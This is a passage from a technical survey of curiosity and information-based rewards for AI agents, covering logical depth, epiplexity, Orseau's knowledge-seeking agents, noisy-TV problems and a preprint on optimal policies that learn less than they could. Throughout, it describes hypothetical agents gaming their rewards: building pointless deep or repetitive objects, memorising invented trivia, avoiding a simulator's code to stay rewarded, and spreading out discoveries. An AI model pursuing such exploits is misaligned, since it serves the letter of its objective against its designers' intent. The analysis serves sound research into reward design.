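The second goal is to measure each object's depth separately and maximise the sum. This gives the agent a reason to protect every animal and every book, but the agent can also compute one deep file and copy it a billion times. Copying takes little computation, so the agent again has an incentive to build huge repetitive objects. The other three goals are to maximise the lowest depth, the highest depth or the product of all the depths.

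Vidal and Delahaye's Bitcoin example shows that pointless computation can satisfy their definition. They say that Bitcoin's blockchain, the shared record of transactions, has great logical depth, and they link depth with intrinsic value. The claim about depth is plausible because each block contains a number that somebody found by trial and error. If this took about 2^70 attempts, a fast program must store the whole number, but a slow one can leave out about 70 bits and search for them. The search helps protect the record against falsification, but a record with the same depth and no users would score just as well.

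Vidal and Delahaye say in their discussion of science that the effort behind a valuable theory must be "well-formed and well-informed". That requirement would exclude the hash record, but their definition of depth doesn't include it.

### Scoring poems and other created works

Mondol and Brown (2021), in *Computational Creativity and Aesthetics with Algorithmic Information Theory*, apply the same measures to creative work, using logical depth to represent a work's value and sophistication to represent its creator's artistry. They judge typicality and novelty by how well a model captures the regularities in the work. A new sonnet is novel in this sense if knowing the existing ones gives little help in compressing it.

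The hash record would have high value but little artistry by these definitions. Requiring both value and artistry would exclude the record, but it might also exclude symphonies if simple physical laws and chance produced their composers.

Short works are a problem for both measures. A 60-character haiku takes 480 bits at eight bits per character, and a program that prints it needs only a constant number of bits more. A slow program can't be much shorter than that, and a model of the haiku doesn't need to be much longer. Brown and Mondol (2021), in *On the Problem of Small Objects*, conclude that headlines, poems and song lyrics can be neither deep nor sophisticated under the usual definitions. They propose restricting the kinds of model allowed, which separates good small works from ordinary ones but gives whoever chooses the models more influence over the result.

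An audience also has to decide whether to believe that a work took effort. *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value* (Mondol, 2021) examines the computing resources needed to create a valuable work and how likely an observer is to verify a claim about that effort. An agent that earns utility from its audience's estimate gains as much from a convincing claim as from a deep object.

Brown and Ventura consider using these ideas to evaluate ethical systems. Brevity isn't enough, since "kill all who oppose us" is a very short ethical system. They look for evidence of substantial thought or computation, but also insist on judging outcomes, because a beautiful argument for a monstrous conclusion has no value.

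### Structure that a limited observer can learn

The hash record is deep because depth measures how long an object takes to produce. Finzi and colleagues instead measure how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data, and call this epiplexity. For a source of data X and a time limit T, they look for the program P that minimises

length(P) + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

among programs that run within the limit, where E means the expected value. The length of the best program is the epiplexity, and the remaining term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that the observer can't predict. This resembles sophistication, except that the model must run in limited time.

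Limiting the observer's computing time changes the scores. A string of zeros has little epiplexity or entropy. Coin flips have high entropy but little epiplexity, and so does the output of a pseudorandom generator if the observer lacks the seed. The hash record also looks random to a time-limited observer, so its enormous depth adds almost nothing to its epiplexity. Books can score highly because an observer that can't simulate the history of the Earth has to learn grammar and facts to predict them.

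Computation can still create epiplexity. The rules of Conway's Game of Life fit in a few lines, and an observer with unlimited time could predict everything by running them. An observer with limited time benefits from learning the moving patterns that emerge, such as gliders, so its model may contain more information than the rules. Finzi and colleagues make a similar point about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from simple rules and games against itself. Classical measures imply that it learned almost nothing, yet the trained model is large and plays at a superhuman level.

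An agent rewarded for epiplexity would therefore have no reason to compute hashes, but it could generate endless learnable trivia. Finzi and colleagues give a simple way to estimate epiplexity, which is to measure the area between a neural network's training loss curve and its final loss. Suppose the agent invents a million words, gives each a random 100-bit definition, and trains the network on the list repeatedly. As the network memorises the list, its loss falls, and the estimate could rise by 100 million bits. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure is relevant to any particular task.

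They propose it as a guide to choosing training data, not as a reward for an agent. Herrmann and Schmidhuber cite this work as a rich account of compression with limited computing power, but base their own measure of interestingness on expected compression progress. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to models of financial markets and also doesn't use it as an agent's reward.

*Financial Epiplexity* also points out that a risk model can learn a lot from a simulator of market crises, but that the epiplexity of the simulator's output can collapse if the model receives the simulator's code. An agent rewarded for the epiplexity of its data, measured relative to what it already knows, would therefore have a reason to build simulators and avoid reading their code.

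## Rewarding surprise and rewarding information gain

An agent that gets more reward by not reading a simulator's code has an incentive to stay ignorant. One alternative is to reward the agent for what it learns about its world, whatever its data look like. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed such an agent, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. It needs no teacher and no outside reward. Orseau placed it halfway between Solomonoff induction, which only makes predictions, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses such predictions to pursue rewards.

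### Three utility functions

Orseau and his co-authors have produced three versions of this knowledge-seeking agent, which Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out in a common notation. All three use the agent's own probability for the history h:

ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · P(h | ν), summed over all worlds ν

Here w(ν) is the prior weight of the world ν, and P(h | ν) is the probability that ν produces the observations in h if the agent takes the actions in h. The agent's choice of actions therefore doesn't count as surprising. The versions differ only in their utility functions:

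- Square: u(h) = −ξ(h)
- Shannon: u(h) = log₂(1/ξ(h))
- KL: u(h) = the information gain, or how far h has moved the agent's beliefs about which world it is in

The names come from the expected utilities. Averaging −ξ(h) over all histories gives minus the sum of the squared probabilities, averaging log₂(1/ξ(h)) gives Shannon's entropy, and averaging the information gain gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

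*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau's paper about agents that can alter their own inputs, explains why the Square version equates an improbable history with knowledge. The paper's worlds are deterministic programs, so ξ(h) is the total weight of the programs consistent with the history. An agent that minimizes ξ(h) therefore rules out as many programs as it can. If four programs are equally probable and an observation rules out three of them, the Square utility rises from −1 to −0.25. Ring and Orseau's agent counts only its knowledge at a fixed distance in the future, so it isn't penalized for learning nothing before then.

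In deterministic worlds, surprise and information gain are equal. Suppose an observation rules out every world except a set with total weight W. The agent gave this observation a probability of W, so its surprise is log₂(1/W). Updating multiplies each surviving world's weight by 1/W, so the divergence of the new beliefs from the old is also log₂(1/W). In the example with four programs, both are 2 bits. Leike notes that the Shannon and KL agents have the same expected utility whenever every world in the class is deterministic.

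The Square and Shannon agents both prefer improbable histories, but they take different risks. Suppose one box shows the same picture half the time and otherwise shows one of 1,024 others at random, while a second box always shows one of 16 pictures at random. The expected surprise is 6 bits for the first box and 4 bits for the second, so the Shannon agent watches the first. The Square agent scores about −0.25 for the first box and −0.06 for the second, so it watches the second. Its utility can't rise above zero, so making the other 1,024 pictures rarer could never raise the first box's score above −0.25.

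### A coin and a fixed bit

Surprise and information gain differ when the world contains chance. Suppose a machine has two buttons. The first flips a fair coin and shows the result. The second shows a bit that was set in advance and never changes. The agent knows how the machine works but gives each value of the fixed bit a probability of 50%. Its class therefore has two worlds, one for each value, and both contain the same coin.

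| How the agent spends ten steps | Square utility | Shannon utility | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at a blank wall | −1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Reading the fixed bit | −0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Flipping the coin | −0.001 | 10 bits | 0 bits |

The first reading of the fixed bit is as surprising as a coin flip, so the Square and Shannon agents have no preference between the two. After reading the bit once, they never want to read it again. If they were already 90% sure of its value, a reading would carry only 0.47 bits of surprise on average, and they would flip the coin every time. The KL agent reads the bit in both cases, and then has no preference between the coin and the wall.

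The expected information gain from an observation e is

Σ w(ν) · KL(P(e | ν) ‖ ξ(e)), summed over all worlds ν

where KL is the divergence of one world's predictions from the agent's average prediction. An experiment is therefore worth doing only if the possible worlds disagree about the result. Both worlds make the same prediction about the coin, so flipping it is worth nothing.

Aslanides and colleagues give two reasons why an agent may be unable to predict an observation: it may be uncertain which world it is in, or the world itself may be noisy. The two add up exactly:

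expected surprise = expected information gain + expected noise

For example, an agent might think a coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. It gives heads a probability of 75%, so its expected surprise is 0.81 bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of noise and a two-headed coin has none, so the expected noise is 0.5 bits. The remaining 0.31 bits are expected information gain. If the coin comes up tails, the agent knows that it is fair, and all the surprise from later flips is noise.

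A KL agent still gets some reward from flipping a coin of unknown bias. If it starts by treating every bias as equally likely, its first 1,000 flips give it about 4.4 bits of information and 726 bits of surprise. A million flips give it about 9.4 bits of information and 721,000 bits of surprise. Doubling the number of flips adds only about half a bit of information, so the agent soon gets more reward from doing something else.

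### The 2013 results

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, introduced the KL agent because earlier versions couldn't handle noise. Their definition works for any prior and any countable class of worlds (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). They focus on the class of all computable worlds, including those with chance events, under a Solomonoff prior.

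They show that the KL agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it doesn't take, which an ordinary Bayesian agent may not do. Someone who always eats at the same restaurant learns to predict the food there, but may stay wrong about every other restaurant. AIXI can likewise stay wrong about actions it hasn't tried, because it stops exploring once its current policy looks good enough. The KL agent has no other goal to weigh against exploration, so it keeps exploring until it can predict the results of those actions too.

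They also show that the agent doesn't count noise as information and avoids traps that it can't escape. An agent in such a trap may have little left to discover and can miss everything it would have learned elsewhere. However, it can judge this risk only by its own probabilities, so it may still enter a trap that it had no reason to suspect.

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) cites a related theorem for both the Shannon and KL agents. If the world is deterministic and computable, the expected utility of each agent's policy converges to that of the best policy.

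These guarantees hold only if the class of worlds includes the true one. If the agent gives the true world a probability of zero, Bayes' rule can never raise it, a situation *AIXIjs* describes as "Bayes Hell". A Solomonoff prior avoids this for every computable world, but only an agent with unlimited computing power could use it exactly.

### What a seed is worth

The KL agent passes the test that compression progress failed. Suppose the agent knows how a pseudorandom generator works but not its n-bit seed. There are 2^n possible seeds, each with a prior weight of 2^−n, and each produces a single stream. Reading the stream rules out seeds, but the true seed always survives, so the weight that remains is at least 2^−n. The information gain therefore can't exceed

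log₂(1/2^−n) = n bits

however long the stream is. Each bit of output rules out about half of the remaining seeds. Soon after the first n bits, an ideal Bayesian agent will almost certainly have identified the right one. It can then predict the rest of the stream, which gives it no further reward.

The table applies this to the machine that encrypts a gigabyte of zeros with a 256-bit key, assuming both agents already know the cipher.

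| When the machine shows the key | Compression progress of a limited agent | Information gain of an ideal Bayesian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stream | About 0 | 256 bits |
| After the stream | About 8 billion bits | 256 bits |
| Never | 0 | 256 bits |

The information gain doesn't depend on the length of the stream or the timing of the key. An agent still gets some reward from fresh keys, but 1,000 rounds yield 256,000 bits instead of eight trillion.

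If the agent doesn't know the cipher, it can also gain information by working it out. In a deterministic world, the total gain can't exceed log₂(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true world. Under a Solomonoff prior, this is the Kolmogorov complexity of the world. If the cipher takes 10,000 bits of code, the agent might gain about 10,300 bits from the first stream and would gain 256 from each later one.

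The Shannon agent would also earn only 256 bits from the encrypted zeros, because the key determines the whole stream. This exploit fails because the agent can weigh all 2^256 keys, not because of the KL formula. Looks's unlimited compressor had to perform the same impossible search. The Shannon agent doesn't need encryption, since eight billion real coin flips would earn it eight billion bits.

An agent that can't carry out the search might treat the stream as noise, gaining nothing until it sees the key and then gaining 256 bits. Suppose instead that it keeps a separate probability for each bit of an unread file, starting at 50% for all eight billion bits. Once it sees the key, it can run the generator and become certain of every bit. If its utility is the sum of the gains on the individual bits, it gets eight billion bits of utility from a 256-bit observation.

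The error is adding up the separate gains. The agent knew that the file came from a 256-bit key, so its total uncertainty about the contents was never more than 256 bits. Keeping a separate probability for each part of the world is a natural shortcut for a limited agent, but it allows the revealed-key exploit again, this time with the key coming before the data.

### Trivia and frozen coin flips

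Even an ideal KL agent may not do anything that people would call research, because its reward for learning any fact is the number of bits needed to settle it. Finding out which of two equally probable physical theories is true earns 1 bit, while reading an unfamiliar ten-digit serial number earns about 33. With compression progress, an agent that discovers a law of nature is at least rewarded for all the data the law explains, whereas with information gain its reward depends only on how improbable the law was beforehand.

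The agent might still study physics to help it gather more facts, for example by building a telescope. But it has no reason to prefer facts about galaxies to facts about gravel, so it will photograph and measure pebbles instead of doing astronomy if that gives it facts faster.

How much the agent gains from data also depends on what counts as a fact. One example is a disk holding a billion bits that the agent hasn't read. The figure for library text is based on the complexity assumed earlier.

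| Contents of the disk | Information gain from reading it |
|---|---|
| Zeros, as the agent already expects | 0 |
| Output of a known generator with a 256-bit seed | 256 bits |
| Library text | About 200 million bits |
| Old coin flips, with each result a fact about the world | 1 billion bits |
| Old coin flips, with the results treated as noise | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same disk. A coin flip that somebody recorded last year is as random as one that happens now, but it has a definite result that the agent can look up. If recorded results count as facts, the agent values a disk of random numbers five times as much as a library.

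Bayes' rule doesn't determine which description is right. In one model there is a single world, which produces heads or tails with probability 50% each. Looking at the coin then gives the agent no information, as with the machine's first button. In another model there are two deterministic worlds, one with heads and one with tails, each with weight 50%. Looking at the coin then gives the agent 1 bit of information. The agent makes the same predictions in both models, so no observation could show that one of them is mistaken.

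An agent can even be undecided between the models. Suppose it gives a weight of 50% to a world with random flips and divides the other 50% equally among 2^N worlds, each with a different sequence of N results built in. After N flips, only one of those deterministic worlds survives, and it has the same weight as the random world. The gain is

½ · log₂(0.5/0.5) + ½ · log₂(0.5/2^−(N+1)) = N/2 bits

The agent therefore earns half a bit per flip, and after the last one it is still undecided.

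The KL agent is thus immune to noise only if the worlds in its class are themselves random. A designer who believes in deterministic physics might instead use a class of deterministic worlds with unknown starting conditions. Every coin flip would then reveal something about those conditions, and the KL agent would become a Shannon agent. It would flip coins as long as nothing else yielded as much as one bit per step.

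A Solomonoff prior over all computable worlds doesn't settle whether noise counts as fact either, because it includes both worlds with the coin flips written into their programs and worlds that leave them to chance. A program with N flips written into it is about N bits longer than one that leaves them to chance, so its weight is tiny. But there are 2^N such programs, and their combined weight shrinks far more slowly than 2^−N as N grows. How much of the noise counts as fact therefore depends on the exact weights, which depend on the choice of universal computer.

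The designer could reward only information about certain questions, such as the laws of physics or the causes of a disease. This would exclude coin flips and serial numbers, but the designer would have to list what matters, as with the weights that Looks proposed.

### Worlds that stop

A Solomonoff prior causes a different problem for the Shannon agent. Some programs print a few observations and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter show how this missing probability can mislead the agent.

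The example has two equally probable worlds and two actions, α and β. If there is no observation after an action, the world has ended. Action α produces an observation only 10% of the time, but the observation is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second, so it identifies the world. Action β produces a 0 half the time in both worlds, so the agent learns nothing from it.

| | Action α | Action β |
|---|---|---|
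| Probability of observing 0 | 5% | 50% |
| Probability of observing 1 | 5% | 0 |
| Probability that the world ends | 90% | 50% |
| Shannon score, ignoring the missing probability | 0.432 | 0.5 |
| Shannon score, after rescaling | 1 | 0 |
| Shannon score, with the end as an observation | 0.57 | 1 |
| Expected information gain, with the end as an observation | 0.1 | 0 |

Without correction, the Shannon agent chooses β, because 0.5 is more than 0.432. Leike and Hutter fix this by rescaling the probabilities of the next observation so that they add up to 1. The agent then expects one bit from α and nothing from β, so it chooses α. The rescaled prior predicts at least as well as the original and is no harder to approximate.

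Rescaling makes the agent behave as though the world could not end. If the designer instead counts the end as a third possible observation, the Shannon agent goes back to choosing β, because whether the world ends is then as unpredictable as a coin flip. The KL agent still chooses α, because the chance of the world ending is the same in both worlds, so the agent can't learn which one it is in from whether the world ends.

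### Approximating the best policy

A knowledge-seeking agent with a Solomonoff prior cannot be an ordinary program, since no program can compute the prior. Leike and Hutter ask how closely a program can approximate such an agent. A quantity is limit computable if a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on it, although we may not be able to tell how close the current guess is. Kolmogorov complexity is limit computable. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal model of an agent should be at least limit computable, because otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it.

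Leike and Hutter consider Shannon and KL agents with a finite lifetime and the rescaled prior. For any margin ε > 0, there is a limit-computable policy whose expected utility is always within ε of the best possible. The margin helps because choosing the best action may require deciding whether two actions are exactly equal or one is slightly better, and ever more accurate guesses may never settle that. For a policy with no margin, they prove only that it is computable at the next level of difficulty, where the program that makes the guesses can also consult an oracle that reports which programs halt. They leave open whether this can be improved, and expect that it can't.

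Information gain can also improve an agent that pursues outside rewards. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent normally follows the policy with the highest expected reward, but acts as a KL agent for a while whenever it could gain more than a threshold amount of information. The threshold falls over time, but slowly enough that the share of steps spent exploring tends to zero. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version and prove that, with suitable discounting of future rewards, its average shortfall from the best possible expected reward tends to zero in every computable world.

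### Whether the total gain is finite

The expected information gain over an agent's whole life can't exceed the entropy of its prior, because the agent can't lose more uncertainty than it had at the start. An agent with 1,000 equally probable worlds can expect to gain at most about 10 bits, however long it lives. Once it has no more information to gain, it has no reason to do anything. Leike notes that the total may be infinite for an agent that lives forever, and that either discounting or a prior with finite entropy prevents this.

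A Solomonoff prior gives each world ν a weight of 2^−K(ν), so the prior's entropy is roughly the sum of 2^−K(ν) · K(ν) over all worlds. A simple comparison shows that this sum diverges. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (Tadaki, 2008) determines whether the corresponding sum for strings converges.

The entropy is infinite. For each n, there is a world that shows n zeros and then ones forever, whatever the agent does. Specifying n takes at most about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, so the weight of this world is at least some constant divided by n(log₂ n)². The length of its program is usually about log₂ n, so the weight multiplied by the length is at least some constant divided by n log₂ n. The sum of these terms over all n diverges.

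The expected gain over an unlimited life is therefore infinite for every policy, since the agent learns n just by watching, and the agent can't use expected gain to choose between policies. Yet in each of these worlds the actual gain is finite, and never more than the world's complexity. The same thing happens in a lottery where every prize is finite but large prizes are common enough to make the average infinite.

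Discounting solves this because the agent can't expect to learn more from an observation than the observation's entropy. With 16 possible observations, that is at most 4 bits per step. If a bit gained one step later is worth 1% less, the total can't exceed 400 bits. But discounting makes the agent impatient. At this rate, 100 bits from an experiment that takes 500 steps are worth about 0.7 bits now, so the agent would rather read a serial number immediately.

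### Gridworlds and trained agents

In 2017, Aslanides and colleagues built a software demonstration of the three knowledge-seeking agents, along with AIXI and its relatives. They said that nobody had run experiments on AIXI's variants before. The agents move around a square grid of empty tiles, walls and reward dispensers. At each step, an agent sees only its latest reward and which of the four neighbouring tiles are walls. A dispenser looks like an empty tile but gives 100 points with some fixed probability θ.

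Such a dispenser is a source of noise as well as reward. Suppose the grid has 100 tiles and the agent knows everything except which tile holds the only dispenser. Finding it yields at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, of information. If θ is 50%, standing on the dispenser also produces 1 bit of surprise per step, so a Shannon agent would collect more than 6.6 bits in seven steps and have an incentive to stay. A KL agent would leave once it was sure of the location.

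An observer could easily mistake the Shannon agent for a reward-seeker, because both would stay on the dispenser. If there were several dispensers, the reward-seeker would prefer the one with the highest θ, while the Shannon agent would prefer the one with θ closest to 50%.

Orseau and colleagues ran toy experiments in 2013 and report that the KL agent behaved as expected. Such small demonstrations can show that the mathematics works as intended, but not that the approach works in a complicated world. Aslanides and colleagues describe their agents as models of rational behaviour and don't offer them as practical learning algorithms.

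For agents based on neural networks, the attraction to noise is called the noisy-TV problem, after a television that shows random pictures and keeps an agent rewarded for surprise watching. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes robust exploration around such televisions as an open problem. A neural network has no exact list of possible worlds, so its designers need a substitute for information gain. One option is to measure how much an observation changes the network's probabilities for its own parameters. The possible parameter values then take the place of the possible worlds, so memorising a list of random numbers may count as learning a great deal.

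*Beyond Noisy-TVs* proposes rewarding learning progress instead, much as Schmidhuber did in 1991, and cites evidence from neuroscience that people monitor their own progress when they explore. An agent with this reward should lose interest in random pictures. But if a television showed an encrypted film and then its key, an agent able to decrypt the film would still earn reward from watching.

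## Optimal policies that learn less than they could

A curious agent can earn the highest possible reward and still miss something it could easily have learned, even without access to an encryption machine. In an October 2026 preprint, Viteri and colleagues work out the best policy for each of several curiosity rewards and ask whether another policy would have learned more. They assume that the agent finds the best policy, so any shortfall in learning comes from the reward, not from poor planning or too little training.

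They wrote the preprint with heavy assistance from AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which they say contributed to the framing, proofs, experiments and writing. They take responsibility for any errors. AI also wrote the accompanying formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They point out that such a check doesn't show that a formula matches the reward another researcher published, but the main examples are small enough to check by hand.

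### When one history can replace another

Suppose one agent records the temperature as 20.4 degrees, and another drops the decimals and records 20. Anyone can turn the first record into the second, but not the reverse, so the first agent has learned more. If the second agent also writes down a coin flip after each reading, it has still learned less, because anyone can add fresh coin flips to the first record.

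Viteri and colleagues apply this idea to policies. A recipe (they call it a decoder) takes the history that one policy collected and produces an imitation of the history that another policy would have collected from the same starting point. The recipe may use random numbers, but nobody tells it which world is the real one. Its error in a given world is

error = ½ · Σ |P(imitated history) − P(real history)|, summed over all possible histories

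The best recipe is judged by its error in the world where it does worst. An error of 0 is a perfect imitation, and guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question by flipping a coin gives an error of ½.

One policy explores at least as well as another if, given enough time to collect data, its history can be used to imitate every finite stretch of the other's history to any desired accuracy. It explores strictly better if the reverse is not true. This comparison requires no prior. If someone uses the history to make a decision with a payoff between 0 and 1, replacing the real history with an imitation lowers the best expected payoff by at most the imitation's error.

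### The alarm and the random display

The main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The possible worlds differ only in whether and when it rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns the display off for good. Playing keeps the display on but gives no advance information about the alarm. In play mode the agent uses a button to choose which of two digits the display shows, and a fair coin determines the digit's colour. In both modes the agent alternates between observing the display and listening for the alarm.

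Inspecting is strictly better exploration than playing. An agent that inspected has the startup answer and a record of every moment at which the alarm could have rung, and a recipe can add the digits and colours because the display's rule is known. An agent that played can't recover the startup answer from silence, because after a million silent moments its history is the same whether the alarm will never ring or is about to ring. Any recipe therefore has an error of at least ½ in one of these cases. If a policy inspects with probability s, its error is (1 − s)/2, however long it runs afterwards.

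Rewards based on beliefs also need a prior. Viteri and colleagues assign a probability of 50% to an alarm that never rings, 25% to one that rings at the first opportunity, 12.5% to one that rings at the second, and so on. The table shows what the best policies do at startup. The count bonus row applies to any fixed lifetime of at least 64 steps, and the other rows assume that the agent discounts future rewards.

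| Reward | What earns it | Startup choice |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon | Surprising observations | Play |
| Square | Observations with a low predicted probability | Play |
| Count bonus | Observations the agent has rarely seen | Play |
| Empowerment | Influence over later observations | Play |
| Information, Brier, Hellinger, Absolute | Changes in belief about the world | Inspect |

The Shannon and Square rewards here are the step-by-step versions from *AIXIjs*. Either startup choice produces 2 bits of surprise. The first display observation then gives 1 more bit to an agent that plays, because the colour is random, and none to an agent that inspects.

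The alarm also surprises the playing agent more. The first time it could ring, the expected surprise is 0.81 bits for an agent that played and 0.5 bits for one that inspected, because the agent that inspected already knows whether to expect an alarm. The Shannon agent is therefore rewarded for its own ignorance as well as for the noise. Playing is also at least as rewarding at every later step, so no choice of discount makes the agent inspect.

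The count bonus comes from a 2016 paper by Marc Bellemare and colleagues. In this example, the bonus is 1/√(n + 1) for an observation that the agent has seen n times before. After an inspection, almost every observation is the same blank, so its bonus soon becomes small. Over 10,000 steps, an agent that inspects receives a total bonus of at most 202, while an agent that keeps pressing one of the play buttons receives at least 278.

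Empowerment measures how many bits of a later observation the agent could determine by its choice of actions. The working display adds 1 bit because the agent chooses the digit. A designer might reasonably want an agent to keep a working control, since imitating the display's output doesn't turn the display back on. So the result shows that empowerment and exploration are different goals, which isn't necessarily a defect in empowerment.

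Three more rewards have optimal policies that learn less than they could, in other small examples where one action reveals an unknown bit. The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied actions with unpredictable results. Its best policy makes three outcomes equally likely, one from reading the bit and two from a random move, so it reads the bit only a third of the time. An agent rewarded for spreading its time evenly over different states never reads it. The method Diversity Is All You Need rewards an agent for having skills that an observer can tell apart, and its best policies read the bit at most half the time.

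### When information gain ties

The preprint's abstract lists information gain among the rewards that fail on the alarm. It fails only without discounting, because every policy then has the same expected information gain over an unlimited life, 2 bits, which is the entropy of the prior. An agent that inspects gets 1 of those bits immediately, while an agent that plays eventually gets both by listening. The Brier reward, which is based on squared changes in probability, also has the same expected total for every policy, ⅔.

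After ten silent opportunities, the chance that the alarm will ever ring is about 0.1%, so on average the playing agent has almost nothing left to learn. The recipe's error is still ½, because the test measures error in the worst world, and there is always a world in which the alarm is about to ring. Most people would say that an agent with 99.9% confidence has learned the answer, so the tie is a weaker objection to information gain than the results for the Shannon and Square agents, which actively avoid the inspection. With any discount below 1, or any fixed lifetime, the information and Brier agents inspect.

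### Four bits at once or three in stages

The four rewards for changes in belief all lead the agent to inspect on the alarm, but they lead to different choices in a second example. Four hidden bits make 16 equally probable worlds. One action, FULL, reveals all four bits immediately. The other, PARTIAL, reveals the first three bits one at a time and never reveals the fourth. The agent can't switch actions after the first step.

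Each reward is a sum over the worlds, computed after every observation from each world's old and new probabilities. The table gives the undiscounted totals. The last column adds a hypothetical third action that reveals all four bits one at a time.

| Reward | Quantity for each world | FULL | PARTIAL | Four bits in stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | new · log₂(new/old) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Brier | (new − old)² | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
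| Hellinger | (√new − √old)² | 1.50 | 1.76 | 2.34 |
| Absolute | Size of new − old | 1.88 | 3 | 4 |

An agent with the Absolute reward chooses PARTIAL and never learns the fourth bit. Under FULL, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1 and the probability of each of the other fifteen falls from 1/16 to 0, so the total movement is 15/16 + 15/16 ≈ 1.88. Under PARTIAL, the first bit doubles the probability of eight worlds and eliminates the other eight, for a total movement of 1. Each later bit also produces a movement of 1.

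The extra reward comes from changes in the probabilities of false worlds. If a false world matches the true one on the first two bits but not the third, its probability rises from 1/16 to 1/8 and then to 1/4 before falling to 0. The agent earns reward for both the rise and the fall. Under FULL, the same world's probability only falls from 1/16 to 0.

Information and Brier rewards don't have this problem because each step's expected reward equals the expected reduction in a fixed measure of uncertainty, which is entropy for information and 1 − Σ p² for Brier. Over several steps, the intermediate values cancel, so dividing the evidence into stages doesn't change the total expected reward. In the Brier row, the stages give 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to the 15/16 that FULL gives at once.

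Viteri and colleagues prove that both the Hellinger and the Absolute agent choose PARTIAL for any discount factor from 0.9 up to 1. Their formulas give lower thresholds, about 0.85 for Hellinger and 0.56 for Absolute. Below its threshold, each agent chooses FULL because it discounts the later bits too heavily.

The economists Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, had already worked out which measures have this cancelling property. They show that a measure of information equals the value of a piece of news to somebody with a decision to make exactly when it is never negative, is zero for news that leaves beliefs unchanged, and has an expected total that doesn't depend on the order in which two pieces of news arrive. They also prove that these measures are the only ways of rewarding information that never give anyone a reason to delay revealing it. An agent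 with the Absolute reward has such a reason, because it gets more reward by spreading out its discoveries.

No measure that behaves like an ordinary distance meets these conditions, which rules out the Absolute reward. The Hellinger formula is the square of a distance, so it needs a separate check. Frankel and Kamenica show that, for a smooth measure that is zero when beliefs don't change, order is irrelevant only if the second derivative with respect to the new belief doesn't depend on the old belief. With two worlds, let q be the old probability of the first world and p its new probability. The second derivatives are

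- Brier: 4
- Information, using natural logarithms: 1/p + 1/(1 − p)
- Hellinger: ½ · [√q/p^1.5 + √(1 − q)/(1 − p)^1.5]

Only the Hellinger expression contains q. At p = 0.5, it equals 2 if q was 0.5 and about 1.55 if q was 0.01.

The Hellinger and Absolute rewards come from the 2013 paper in which Orseau and colleagues showed that their information-seeking agent learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. The four-bit example doesn't contradict their theorems, which concern what the agent can still do from its current position. After PARTIAL, no action reveals the fourth bit, so there is nothing left to predict wrongly. The newer test starts from the beginning, so it counts opportunities the agent has given up.

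### Ideal compression with two buttons

Looks's example of a hidden seed works against compression progress only if the agent has limited computing power. Viteri and colleagues remove that limit. Their compressor finds the shortest descriptions exactly, keeps its whole history and never runs out of time. It describes a history h with the help of a model m, at a cost of

cost(m, h) = K(m) + K(h | m)

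where K(h | m) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h when it receives m as input. After each observation the compressor adopts the cheapest model, and the agent's reward is the number of bits this saves on the current history.

The agent faces two buttons, left and right. One shows an unknown bit that distinguishes the two possible worlds, and the other shows the result of a fair coin flip. After the first press, every observation repeats the first one whatever the agent does, so the agent sees only the bit or only the coin flip.

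Suppose the left button shows the unknown bit. An agent that presses it sees 0 or 1 with equal probability, and then sees the same digit forever. If the designer swaps the wiring so that the left button shows the coin flip, the agent sees the same kind of history. The compressor receives only the actions and observations, so every policy has the same expected compression progress under both wirings. If pressing left first is optimal under the original wiring, it is also optimal under the swapped wiring, where it reveals nothing about the world.

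The theorem shows that, for any ideal compressor of this kind, at least one of the two wirings has an optimal policy that never learns the unknown bit, although pressing the other button would have revealed it at once. It doesn't show that every optimal policy misses the bit, that the same wiring has such a policy for every compressor, or that compression progress fails in general.

The theorem also requires the designer to fix the compressor's language, starting model and background knowledge before choosing the wiring. An information-gain agent that knows the wiring has an advantage over the compressor, because it expects 1 bit from the informative button and nothing from the other. The compressor's scores might change if its background knowledge included the wiring, and Viteri and colleagues leave that comparison open.

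As with the recorded coin flips in the previous section, the information-gain agent can tell the two bits apart only because its designer has listed one as a fact about the world and the other as chance. The difference would show only if somebody restarted the machine in the same world. The informative button would then show the same digit again, while the other button would show the result of a new flip.

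### Two languages, one infinite reward

Viteri and colleagues show that the total an ideal compressor earns from one digit repeated forever can be infinite or finite, depending on small details of the language in which it writes its programs. They construct two such languages. In both, the compressor can run any ordinary program by putting a fixed number, L, of ones in front of it. The languages differ in their shortest instructions.

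In the first language, the one-bit program 0 copies the model. If an ordinary program for the history takes k bits, the compressor can describe the whole history as its model in L + k bits and then copy it with 1 more, for a total of L + k + 1. Any other model requires the prefix of L ones twice, once to describe the model and once to describe the history. If L is large enough, this always takes more bits, so the compressor's best model is always an exact copy of its history.

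The history grows at every step, so the old copy goes out of date. Replacing it saves at least 1 bit each time, so the agent's total reward over an unlimited life is infinite whichever button it pressed. Every policy is then optimal, including those that learn nothing.

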